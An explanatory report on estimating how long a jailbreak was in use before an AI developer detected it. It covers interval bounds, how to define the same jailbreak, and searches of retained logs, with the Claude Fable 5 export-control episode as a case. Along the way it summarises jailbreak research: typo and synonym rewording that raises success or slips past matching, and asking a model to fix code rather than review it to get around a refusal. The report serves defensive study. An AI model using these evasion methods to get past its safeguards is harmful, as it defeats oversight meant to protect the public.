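# Estimating how long a jailbreak was exploited before the developer detected it

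## The interval to be estimated and the dates that bound it

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers usually learn of one after people have begun to use it, through a researcher's report, a user's forum post or a scan of old conversations. By then it may have been in use for an afternoon or for most of the model's life. Nobody flagged the first use when it happened, so the developer has to estimate its date from partial records, chiefly stored conversations, public posts, outside reports and the model's release date.

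### The safeguards

Developers use refusal training to teach a model to decline certain requests. They also run classifiers alongside the model, which are smaller AI systems that check traffic as it arrives and block what they classify as harmful. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that screens every request with one classifier, checks the request and response together with another, and logs each incident that either one blocks.

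The AI developer Anthropic uses the term "offline monitoring" for reviewing stored traffic after responses have been sent. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the classifiers used for this can outperform real-time ones because no user is waiting for them, and they may reveal jailbreaks already in use.

A blocked request is recorded in an incident log, but a successful jailbreak may leave no record except the conversation itself, stored among millions of ordinary ones, because the classifiers did not flag it. Evidence of first use therefore tends to be in traffic that looked harmless at the time, and it lasts only as long as the developer stores that traffic.

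### The dates in a jailbreak's life

Eight dates matter, and different people hold the record of each.

| Date | What happens | Where a record may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Model release | The developer opens the model to users | Public announcement |
| Technique found | Someone works out a method that could get past the safeguards | Usually only with the finder |
| First successful use | The method first works against this model | The developer's logs, while they last |
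| First harmful use | Someone first uses the method to do harm | Logs, though the purpose is often unclear from them |
| First public posting | The method appears where others can copy it | The site, or an archive of it |
| First evidence reaching the developer | A report, post or alert arrives, whether or not anyone grasps its meaning | Inboxes, bounty records, alert queues |
| Detection | The developer recognises the jailbreak as such | Internal incident records |
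| Fix | A change to the model or its classifiers stops the method working | Deployment records |

The table shows the typical order of the dates, but the order can vary. Someone may carry a technique over from an older model, so that its discovery comes before the release. An attacker may also find a technique and hold it back. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a toy model of that choice, in which the chance that a saved jailbreak still works halves every *h* months while model capabilities double every *τ* months. If the value of a working jailbreak is proportional to capability, the expected value after a wait of Δ months is proportional to 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h), so waiting raises the expected value whenever *h* is longer than *τ*. An attacker may therefore find a technique well before anyone uses it.

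Public posting matters in its own right because it changes who can use the method. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity gives the top discoverability score to a technique that is already public and the bottom score to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

The first evidence of a jailbreak and its detection can be days or weeks apart, though they are easily confused. Some evidence comes through channels that the developer has built for the purpose. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, for example, pays outside researchers for jailbreaks, and its stated aims include testing whether the company's own monitoring notices them. Other evidence cannot be acted on immediately. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, and ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports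 that, by Anthropic's account, the government had offered only verbal evidence. A developer with only verbal evidence may not yet be able to reproduce the jailbreak, and so has not necessarily detected it.

### The discovery lag

The discovery lag is the time from first use to detection:

discovery lag = date of detection − date of first use

First use means the earliest successful use against the given model, by anyone and for any purpose. Deciding which prompts count as the same jailbreak is a separate choice that can change this date. The lag excludes the time from detection to fix, when the jailbreak still works. That later period is better documented. According to Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, adjusting its classifiers can often resolve a vulnerability in 1–10 days, and building a new classifier took 30–40 minutes, plus one to two hours for evaluation, not counting any delay in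 putting it into production.

The length of the lag determines how much old traffic the developer needs to search. An incident at Anthropic gives an idea of the scale. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain (2026)*, a secondary account, a classifier for biological risks never ran on the company's contractor-feedback traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, which came to 133 million conversations from about 50,000 people. Anthropic scanned the retained logs with one of its models, and its staff then audited 62 flagged conversations by hand and found no misuse that gave attackers actionable help. The gap also led Anthropic to raise its published rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

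The lag also affects whether users obtained harmful output before the fix, which only stops later requests. In *Rapid Response*, a study of patching jailbreaks from a few examples, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue that quick patching can mitigate misuse if developers identify a jailbreak before malicious actors exploit it, but may be inadequate where a single output can cause substantial harm. A short lag is more reassuring where harm requires sustained help. Anthropic's report assumes that someone building a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. A lag of three days leaves little time for that, but three months is plenty.

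Some developers also base a safety argument on an assumed detection time. Clymer and colleagues write such an argument, which they call a safety case, for a hypothetical developer. One of its claims is that the developer corrects its deployment within a month of identifying a rising risk, a period they acknowledge is arbitrary. They then simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak, one that works for any request, suddenly defeats all safeguards. With their example settings, risk crosses the acceptable threshold three months after the jailbreak emerges.

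The three-month period starts when the jailbreak emerges and the one-month period starts when the developer recognizes the problem, which leaves about two months to notice it. If noticing takes longer, the argument fails even if the developer then makes every repair on schedule. In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues let the one month cover both noticing and mitigating, which would leave less than a month for noticing. The comparison is cautious in one respect, because the simulation gives the jailbreak to every would-be attacker at once, while a real first use may involve a single person. Clymer and colleagues also concede that a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

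### Bounds from one side

Very few records give the date of first use. If a log entry from 10 April contains the jailbreak, first use happened on or before that date, but the entry doesn't show whether anyone used the jailbreak on 9 April. The model's release date is the earliest that anyone other than the developer and its testers could have used a jailbreak against it, because they had no access before then.

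Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, apply the same logic to software vulnerabilities. They treat each accurate dated record as an upper bound on the moment it documents, because a catalogue lists a flaw after someone has seen it exploited and an observer reports an attack after observing it. Of several such records they keep the earliest, which is the tightest. For jailbreaks, let *D* be the date of detection, *A* the latest date before which first use was impossible, and *B* the date of the earliest known use. Then

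*D* − *B* ≤ discovery lag ≤ *D* − *A*

Finding an earlier use in the logs can move *B* earlier and so raise the minimum lag, but it can never lower the maximum. To lower the maximum, the developer needs evidence that the jailbreak was not in use up to some date, which is much harder to get. An empty search result would be enough only if the traffic logs were still complete and the search had full recall, meaning that it finds every true use. Often the release date is the only firm limit on the maximum lag.

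Both limits also depend on the dates being accurate. A record that gives only a day could refer to any moment in that day. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy account for this in their calculations, so two events recorded on the same day have an interval between minus one day and plus one day, and their order is unknown. Similarly, a lag of 47 days between two calendar dates could be up to a day shorter or longer.

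### Censoring and truncation

In statistics, a case is censored when it is in the data but its date or duration is known only to lie before, after or between certain values. A jailbreak whose first use is known only to fall between the model's release and the earliest log entry is censored. So is one that the developer has detected but not yet fixed, because its time to fix is known only to be longer than the time elapsed so far.

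Truncation means that a case is missing from the data altogether. A jailbreak that the developer has not detected has no detection date, so it has no lag to record. Jailbreaks that take longer to detect are more likely to be undetected, and so missing, at any given time. The known lags therefore tend to be shorter than lags overall.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources (2026)* gives a laboratory example that measures delays in observations rather than days. In one set of 10,640 test streams, each with a switch at a known point, the detector raised an alarm after the switch in 507, always within 11 observations. The experimenters know about the other 10,133 streams because they built them. A developer who saw only the alarms would record 507 short delays and have no sign that the other streams existed.

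An analyst can keep a censored case in the analysis and record its limits, but a truncated case is missing from the data, so the analyst has to reason about it using other information.

### An invented case

The following hypothetical example is used throughout. A developer releases a model on 1 March and detects a jailbreak of it on 30 June. The developer keeps ordinary logs for 30 days, its retention window, so on the day of detection they reach back to 31 May. The earliest use it finds in them is on 3 June. A public post describing the jailbreak dates from 5 June. The developer keeps flagged conversations longer, and one of them shows the jailbreak working on 14 May.

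| Record | Date | Limit on first use | Limit on the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model release | 1 March | No earlier than 1 March | At most 121 days |
| Flagged conversation | 14 May | No later than 14 May | At least 47 days |
| Earliest hit in ordinary logs | 3 June | No later than 3 June | At least 27 days |
| Public post | 5 June | No later than 5 June, if the method worked when posted | At least 25 days |

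The date of first use is censored, meaning we know only that it fell in the 74 days from 1 March to 14 May. The discovery lag is therefore between 47 and 121 days.

The flagged conversation shows that the jailbreak was in use before 3 June. Without it, the developer would probably have concluded that the jailbreak had just appeared, because the ordinary logs begin on 31 May and the search found nothing in them until 3 June. Either few people were using the jailbreak at the end of May or the search missed some of them.

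The two ends of the range can also lead to different decisions. If Clymer and colleagues' example leaves two months for noticing, a lag of 47 days is acceptable and one of 121 days is not. If the month has to cover noticing too, even the 47-day minimum is too long. The review of old traffic will lack ordinary logs for at least 17 days when the jailbreak existed, from 14 to 30 May.

### What developers have published

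A short search in October 2026 of developers' reports, research papers and press coverage found no published discovery lag for a named jailbreak at a named developer. The search may have missed one, and developers may well have unpublished figures.

The Fable 5 episode is the best-dated case that the search found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the release to 9 June. Export controls followed on 12 June, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone the same day. By 30 June it had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The paper doesn't say when the Amazon researchers or anyone else first used the technique. Because the model was new, the lag between first use on the public release and detection can have been at most three days if detection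 came on 12 June, and at most 21 if it came only at the end of the review on 30 June.

The contractor incident has a longer and clearer duration, about eleven months, but the undetected problem was a missing classifier, not a jailbreak. Its start could be traced to a configuration setting, whereas a jailbreak has no such setting to mark when it began. The Next Web describes a second failure on the same platforms, also not a jailbreak, in which a few contractors obtained an API key and used models without authorisation, outside their assigned work. An outside tip exposed it in April 2026, after the access path had been open for several weeks.

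In its 2025 report, Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". If one such jailbreak appeared every hundred days, that would allow ten to twenty days from posting to fix. This count begins when the jailbreak becomes public, so it leaves out any earlier private use. The report treats private use separately, and Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker would find such a jailbreak well before everyone else who is looking. Measured discovery lags would directly test that judgement.

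Academic datasets cannot supply the dates of first use and detection either. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests from February to December 2023. They write that testing on the providers' own traffic would be most accurate, but that data privacy restrictions make it infeasible. Their jailbreak dates come largely from archived copies of a website where users shared and voted on prompts, so they record when a jailbreak appeared publicly, not when it was first used or detected.

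Software security has kept public records for far longer, but they have a similar gap. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date the public disclosure for 98% of them, but could not find when someone told the vendor or when the vendor acknowledged it for any of them.

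## Deciding what counts as the first use

Before searching the records, a developer has to decide which prompts count as the same jailbreak, and the discovery lag depends on that decision. People rarely pass a jailbreak on word for word. They put in their own request, change a few words, translate the prompt, or borrow only the idea and write their own prompt. A developer who treats all of these as one jailbreak will often find an earlier first use than one who accepts only exact copies.

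There are four units to choose from. The exact text is the full prompt, character for character. The template is the prompt with its harmful request removed. The family takes in every prompt that the developer treats as a variant. The general technique is the underlying idea, such as role-play. An exact copy also uses the template, a prompt with that template also belongs to the family, and the whole family uses the technique. First use is the earliest date in whichever set the developer picks, and adding prompts to a set can only leave that date alone or move it back. So, with ≤ meaning "no later than",

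first use of the technique ≤ of the family ≤ of the template ≤ of the exact text

Defining the jailbreak narrowly can make its first use appear later, which shortens the estimated lag before detection. A developer could therefore report a short lag without having detected the jailbreak any sooner.

### Exact text

Exact text is the easiest unit to search for. A computer can reduce each prompt to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and look for identical ones, and two analysts with the same logs will get the same date. But the full prompt includes the harmful request, which differs from user to user. Ignoring differences in line endings, trailing spaces and blank lines helps very little. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark from the neighbouring field of malicious add-ons for AI agents, doing so reduced the number of distinct texts among 8,414 records only from 7,562 to 7,539.

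Small changes to a jailbreak prompt can greatly affect how often it works. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran jailbreak prompts collected from forums and websites against three dated versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT. The average success rate was 0.685 on the March version and 0.671 on the June version, but 0.103 on the November version. The November version refused even simple arithmetic when an old jailbreak prompt came with it, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard against the prompts themselves. When they changed 1%, 5% and 10% of the words by adding random typos, the success rate of the most effective prompt rose from 0.477 to 0.517, 0.778 and 0.857. The average across prompts also rose, though not steadily, from 0.103 to 0.269, 0.388 and 0.279.

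These numbers describe one safeguard in late 2023 and are weak evidence about current models, but their implication for dating still holds. Suppose someone used a prompt from spring onwards, found it blocked in November, and got it working again by changing one word in twenty. If the developer detects the altered prompt and searches for that exact text, the first use will appear to be in November, and the estimated lag will be months too short. A search for the original text would find the spring uses but miss everything after the change.

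*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that compares incoming prompts with a store of known jailbreaks, and tests it against rewording. The experimenters swapped synonyms into 1,440 jailbreak prompts for up to 20 rounds, stopping when a prompt no longer resembled the store closely enough to match. Only 232 prompts (16.1%) got that far, and 20 of those (1.4% of the 1,440) jailbroke the target model, compared with 4.9% of the original prompts. One explanation they offer is that the swaps weakened whatever made the prompts work. The fall from 4.9% to 1.4% probably overstates this effect, because the 1.4% counts every prompt the defence caught as a failure, and about one in twelve of the 232 that escaped it succeeded.

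For dating the first use, the more useful result is that five in six prompts stayed recognisable after rewording. A similarity search would have found these prompts, while a hash search would have missed them. However, swapping synonyms changes a prompt much less than translating it or giving it a new story would.

### Template, family and technique

People usually share a jailbreak as a template. Piet and colleagues describe a malicious prompt as an exploit followed by a payload, the harmful request, and the website they drew on listed jailbreaks with a blank where the request should go. Searching for the template finds every use that filled in the blank, whatever the request. It works less well for prompts with no clean blank, such as jailbreaks that spread the request through a story or over several turns, or that work for only one request. Piet and colleagues left out multi-turn and single-purpose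 jailbreaks, so their dataset can't show how often this happens. Searching for a template also has part of the same problem as searching for exact text, because a reworded template counts as a new one.

Developers usually want to know how long a weakness was open to people who knew of it, and the first use of any prompt in the family comes closest to dating that. But somebody has to decide which prompts belong to the family. Shen and colleagues sorted 1,405 prompts by wording into 131 groups, using a similarity threshold they chose by trial. A different threshold would have given different groups and, for some of them, different first dates.

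Another way to draw the boundary is to ignore wording and compare what the prompts are made of. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) breaks each jailbreak into building blocks, drops those that every candidate shares, and measures the overlap between what remains:

similarity(*u*, *v*) = |*P*(*u*) ∩ *P*(*v*)| / |*P*(*u*) ∪ *P*(*v*)|

Here *P*(*u*) is the set of remaining blocks in prompt *u*. If one prompt has blocks *a*, *b* and *c* and another has *a*, *b* and *d*, they share two of the four distinct blocks, so their similarity is 0.5. The leaderboard uses this to discount near-duplicates. With equal weights, its formula counts these two prompts as 4/3 distinct jailbreaks. Paraphrasing a prompt without changing its blocks doesn't affect the similarity, but the measure depends on a prewritten list of blocks, which won't include a brand-new trick.

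The general technique is the unit least affected by wording, and using it can also help a developer judge whether it had reason to expect the jailbreak. But a technique can be very broad. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the dialogues from a red-teaming challenge, in which participants tried to break a model's safeguards, and found impersonation or fictional scenarios in 696 of them (51.0%). If half of all attempts share a technique, its first use against a popular model will probably fall within days of release. The lag will then be roughly the age of the model, which is almost useless for measuring how quickly the developer noticed a particular jailbreak.

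### Testing whether two prompts are the same jailbreak

Similarity of wording is the easiest test to run, and it can cover millions of conversations. It misses translated or rewritten variants, and it also matches innocent prompts. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character. Two prompts can also look nearly identical to a human reader and work very differently. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, summarises research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on jailbreaks written to look like a model's own internal reasoning. When the researchers reworded the text to remove that style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. An early prompt that closely matches a later jailbreak may therefore never have worked.

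To check whether an earlier prompt used the same jailbreak as a later one, an analyst could replace the request in each with the same set of harmful questions and see whether both prompts produce harmful answers to the same ones. Piet and colleagues built a similar test to find new jailbreaks. Their system separates the suspected exploit from the rest of the prompt, attaches it to several known harmful questions, and checks whether a model gives harmful answers. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks.

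Replaying fails for narrow jailbreaks, which don't work with other requests. It can also wrongly link two unrelated universal jailbreaks, because both work with nearly any request. And it has to use the model and safeguards as they stood on the day of the original conversation. An analyst who replayed a March 2023 prompt against the November version of GPT-3.5 would often have gotten a refusal, even though the prompt had worked in March.

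The remaining test is whether the fix for one prompt would have blocked the other. It ties the definition to something the developer controls and gives a yes or no answer for each old conversation, but the answer depends on how broad the fix is. *Rapid Response* used a language model to expand each example jailbreak into more variants. More variants generally made the defences stronger, so a developer that put more effort into its fix would also get a larger family and possibly an earlier first use. OpenAI's suspected safeguard of November 2023 was too narrow. It stopped many old prompts but let through copies with a few typos, so under this test each misspelt copy would be a new jailbreak. A very broad fix may block unrelated jailbreaks and a good deal of harmless traffic.

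These tests work best together. Similarity can find candidates in the logs, replay can show which of them worked, and the fix can help settle doubtful cases at the edge of the family. Setting the similarity threshold before looking at the dates prevents anyone from choosing it for the answer it gives.

### Attempted, successful and harmful use

An attempt is any use of the jailbreak against the model, whether or not it works. A successful use gets the model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A use is harmful if somebody does harm with the output or intends to. The discovery lag starts at the first successful use, whatever its purpose, though the first harmful use matters more for judging damage.

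Counting the first attempt as the first use, instead of the first success, gives an earlier date and a longer lag before detection. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, success rates ranged from 9.4% to 17.2% depending on the type of jailbreak. If each attempt succeeded independently at those rates, the first success would come on average at about the sixth to the eleventh attempt. Some participants also got what they wanted by asking directly, so a harmful answer in a log doesn't prove that anyone used a jailbreak.

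Someone also has to judge whether an attempt succeeded. Shen and colleagues counted a response as a success only if it answered the forbidden question, so a general description of the subject counted as a failure. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated judges and found that their agreement with human labels varied substantially, even when they used the same underlying model. The better methods broke the judgement into parts, such as first checking whether the model refused and then whether its answer was specific.

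False successes matter more for a first date than for an average, because a single one at the start of the record sets the date. Suppose an automated judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and people made 200 failed attempts before the first real success. The chance of at least one false success among them is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and any such error would make the estimated first use too early. A person should read the earliest hits in date order until they find a clear success.

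### This model or any model

A jailbreak can also be older than the model it is used against. Shen and colleagues found that prompts written for ChatGPT worked on other companies' models. The most effective prompt had a success rate of 0.910 on PaLM2, which Google released on 7 June 2023. It belonged to a group of similar prompts that people had been posting since 8 February, about four months before that release. The group can't have been used against PaLM2 before June, but if the early posts worked, it was used against some model by February.

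The discovery lag starts from the jailbreak's first use against the given model, because nobody can notice the misuse of a model that doesn't exist yet. The older date, from use against an earlier model, helps show whether the developer could have tested for the jailbreak before release. Comparisons between models need some care, because what counts as a jailbreak depends on each model's safeguards. Dolly, an open model in the same study, answered 85.7% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak, so a successful prompt against Dolly is weak evidence that the prompt had any effect.

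### The case of Claude Fable 5

Most of these choices came up over Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 and withdrew three days later. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and documented a way past its safeguards to information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the problem with White House officials and the Treasury Secretary.

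The next day the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. The export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison's script, which kept sending requests to the model, stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

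Anthropic said that evening that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, along with a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. That supports 12 June, not 30 June, as the latest date for detection, which would make the lag at most three days for the released model. The lag may have been shorter, since Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, found it unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. The three-day limit doesn't cover people with early access. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and any of their testers could have tried the same technique.

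Amazon's researchers may not have been the first to use the technique either. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it. The evidence is thin, since Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access with the company. If the suspicion were correct, the first use and perhaps the first harmful use would be earlier than Amazon's test, but any use of the public model would still fall within the three days.

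*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, gives the fullest public description of the technique. Moussouris runs the company Luta Security, and Anthropic gave her the Amazon paper to review. She says the researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, and new code with planted flaws, and asked several models to review it for security problems, which Fable 5 refused to do. When they asked the models to fix the code instead, they got patches, and through several manual steps they turned these into scripts for testing the patches. In her view this was "not a guardrail bypass" but ordinary defensive work, and blocking it would make the model worse at repairing software. According to a passage Willison quotes, she told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

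Government officials disagreed, maintaining that the technique unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One told Axios that other models posed no such threat because they didn't surpass Mythos's level. There is a reasonable argument for their concern because, as Kahn points out, the model had to find the flaws to fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in somebody else's code. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Amodei refused. That complaint concerns the time from detection to fix, not the discovery lag.

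Anthropic's position falls between the two. In its June statement, it called the technique a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". In its later account, published on 30 June, it accepts that the researchers had bypassed the safeguards but puts the result in the least serious category. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says the technique bypassed the safeguards only for requests in that margin. It also says that weaker models found the same flaws.

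In one case, Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic lists exploit development among the activities it expects its safeguards to block, so this looks like something they were meant to prevent. Anthropic answers that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. That is a good argument that the jailbreak did little harm, but it doesn't show that there was no jailbreak. Anthropic's draft severity scale makes the same distinction, since it still rates a technique that adds no capability, as "Informational". Under the definition used for the discovery lag, the exploit demonstration is the best candidate for a successful use, and the requests that only produced patches are doubtful.

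The choice of unit changes the answer even more. For the exact prompts in Amazon's report, the earliest possible public use is 9 June. The general technique, asking a model to fix code when a request to inspect it would fail, has no meaningful first date, because people had been asking models to fix code long before Fable 5. Those requests weren't jailbreaks on models that didn't block inspection requests. Anthropic's new classifier doesn't settle the boundary either. It targets the behaviour described in the report rather than specific wording, so a test based on it would group together any prompts that produce that behaviour. Anthropic concedes that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, and Moussouris later criticised safeguards that shut out defenders in this way.

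### One log, four dates

In the earlier invented example, a developer released a model on 1 March and detected a jailbreak on 30 June. Here, the jailbreak is a role-play prompt that matches the one in the public post of 5 June word for word. The developer has ordinary logs and flagged conversations for this model, as well as flagged conversations from its previous one.

| Date | What the record contains | Result |
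|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Reworded variant, used on the previous model | Worked |
| 4 March | A different role-play prompt, unrelated in wording | Worked |
| 2 May | Reworded variant | Model refused |
| 14 May | Another reworded variant | Worked |
| 3 June | Same template with a different harmful request | Worked |
| 6 June | Exact text of the detected prompt | Worked |

Each unit gives a different first success against the current model, and so a different minimum lag.

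| Unit | Earliest known success | Lag to 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 6 June | At least 24 days |
| Template | 3 June | At least 27 days |
| Family | 14 May | At least 47 days |
| General technique | 4 March | At least 118 days |

If the developer counted attempts, the family's first date would move back to 2 May and the minimum lag would be 59 days. If it counted use against any model, the first date would be 20 January, before the current model existed. The maximum lag against the current model is 121 days whichever unit the developer counts.

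A developer should report at least two of these dates, usually those for the template and the family. The template's date is easier for someone else to reproduce, while the family's date is closer to how long the weakness was open. If a jailbreak has no separable template, as with Fable 5, the developer can use the date for the exact text instead. The report should state the rule behind each date, including the similarity threshold and the test for success. In the invented case, the developer could write: "The template's earliest known success was on 3 June, which gives a lag of at least 27 days. The earliest known success of any variant that our fix blocks was on 14 May, which gives a lag of at least 47 days. We also found one refused attempt on 2 May and one success on our previous model on 20 January." A reader who disagrees with the developer's definition can then use the other date.

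## Searching retained logs for earlier uses

Once a developer decides what counts as the same jailbreak, it can search its stored conversations for earlier uses. A match is better evidence than almost any other record because it shows the date, the prompt and the model's answer together. But developers delete most of their logs within weeks, and no search finds every use in the logs that remain.

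### The procedure

The developer should stop deleting old logs as soon as it detects a jailbreak, before working out what to search for, because with a 30-day retention window it loses the oldest day of traffic every day. In the invented case, the developer detected the jailbreak on 30 June, when its ordinary logs went back to 31 May. The earliest use of the template in those logs was on 3 June. If the developer had kept deleting old logs until 4 July, its ordinary logs would have begun on 4 June and it would have lost that conversation. Anthropic warns enterprise customers who set their own retention periods that expired data "cannot be recovered".

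Published policies leave some room for a freeze. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* allows the company to store traffic for longer if needed to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI reserves the same right where longer storage is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. It is a legal question whether either exception would cover freezing all traffic, most of which comes from people unconnected to the jailbreak. A less intrusive option is to immediately run a loose filter over the oldest days of logs and preserve only the conversations it flags.

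Next, the developer collects seed examples, the known prompts used to build the search. These include the prompt that led to detection and any version in a public post or outside report. Failed attempts are also useful seeds, because whoever invented the jailbreak probably tried several versions before one worked. Holding back a few known uses and checking whether the search finds them gives a rough estimate of its recall.

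The developer then builds the search and runs it backwards from the days just before detection. Wording tends to change gradually, so prompts from mid-June are likely to resemble late-June prompts more than April prompts do, and the developer uses each week's confirmed hits as seeds for searching the week before. If the developer can't stop the logs from being deleted, it should start with the oldest days instead, since it will lose those first.

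A person has to read at least the oldest hits to confirm that each is the same jailbreak and that it worked, but privacy rules can restrict this. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small set of approved reviewers can read stored conversations with the company's most capable models, for example after an automated system has flagged them. On one of OpenAI's retention plans, the company stores encrypted conversations but excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. An automated search of such logs could produce a hit that nobody at the developer is allowed to check.

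Each confirmed hit may contain wording that the original seeds lacked. The developer adds the new variants to the seeds and searches again, until a round produces neither an earlier date nor a new variant. In the invented case the developer searches both its ordinary logs, which begin on 31 May, and the flagged conversations, which it keeps for longer. The rounds might go like this:

| Round | What the developer searches for | Earliest success on the current model | Where the record is |
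|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact text of the detected prompt | 6 June | Ordinary logs |
| 2 | Its template, with any request | 3 June | Ordinary logs |
| 3 | Rewordings of the template | 14 May | Flagged conversations |
| 4 | Rewordings of the 14 May prompt | 14 May | Flagged conversations |

Round 4 doesn't change the date, but it finds a refused attempt from 2 May, also among the flagged conversations, that uses yet another wording. The developer runs a fifth round with that wording as a seed, finds nothing new and stops. Each round can drift a little further from the original until the search is collecting a different jailbreak, so the developer should check that every new variant fits the definition of the family it chose at the start.

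The date of the earliest hit can also stop moving back because there are no older logs to search. If hits are as frequent on the oldest stored day as in the following week, the jailbreak was almost certainly in use before that day, and the date of the earliest hit reflects only how far back the logs go.

### Four kinds of search

Text matching looks for identical or nearly identical strings. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies. To find near copies as well, a developer can cut each prompt into shingles, which are short overlapping runs of words, and count how many two prompts share. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word prompt alters five of its 96 five-word shingles and leaves the other 91 unchanged. Google creates "anonymized shingles" from traffic to one version of its Gemini 4 Argon model when it looks for patterns of abuse.

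Text matching takes little enough compute to run on every stored conversation, but it misses most rewritten prompts. While cleaning their data, Piet and colleagues searched 1,638 prompts from online forums for stock phrases common in universal jailbreaks. The search returned 318 prompts, of which 223 were universal jailbreaks. They read the other 1,320 by hand and found 715 more, so the search had caught only about 24%. A search for the phrases of a single jailbreak family would probably do better, because this one had to cover every kind of universal jailbreak.

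Embedding similarity compares texts by meaning. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer computes one embedding for each conversation and can then compare them all with new seeds with little computation, which suits a search that runs in rounds. The method also matches harmless role-play requests. The closest available measurement is of a variant in which Piet and colleagues trained only a small final layer on top of an unchanged language model. Trained on one month of labelled prompts, it found 96.4% of jailbreaks over the whole dataset while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts. Plain similarity search would probably do worse because it has no labelled training data.

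A classifier learns to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts by training on labelled examples of both. Piet and colleagues built one by adjusting all the parameters of a small language model. It found 95.8% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, or 99.7% when they retrained it every week. Performance depends heavily on the examples. PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta, found 86.9% on the same data, even at a higher false alarm rate of 1%.

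Developers can replay suspected prompts with known harmful requests to search logs for jailbreaks, as well as to compare two prompts. Piet and colleagues replayed each candidate with ten requests, each for a different type of harm, and counted the prompt as a jailbreak if the answers covered at least five types. They thought replaying every prompt would take too much computation, so they first discarded any conversation whose response a toxicity filter rated harmless. This filtering reduces recall. The system found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer but only 81.5% of all attempts.

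| Search | Cost | Share found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text match | Very low | About 24% in a forum collection | 30% of hits |
| Embedding similarity | One small-model pass per conversation | 96.4% for the closest tested method | 1% of harmless prompts |
| Trained classifier | Labelled examples, then one pass per conversation | 95.8% to 99.7% | 0.1% of harmless prompts |
| Replay | At least ten model calls per candidate | 95.9% of successes, 81.5% of attempts | 1% of harmless prompts |

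The text-match figures aren't comparable with the others, because they come from a collection in which more than half the prompts were jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are rare in a developer's logs, so even a low false alarm rate produces mostly false hits. Suppose a million conversations contain 100 uses of the jailbreak. A classifier that finds 96% of them at a false alarm rate of 0.1% returns 96 real uses and about 1,000 harmless conversations, so about one hit in eleven is real. Over the 133 million contractor conversations at Anthropic, the same rate would have produced about 133,000 false hits, far more than the 62 conversations that Anthropic's staff read by hand.

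Developers therefore need to run the quick methods first and the slower ones on what remains. Piet and colleagues did something like this when they checked their supposedly harmless data, which came from real conversations on a public chatbot service. They ran each prompt through an open model called Mistral, flagged the toxic answers, and read the 1,200 flagged conversations by hand. They found jailbreaks in 54 of them. This search would have missed any jailbreak that worked on the original chatbot but not on Mistral.

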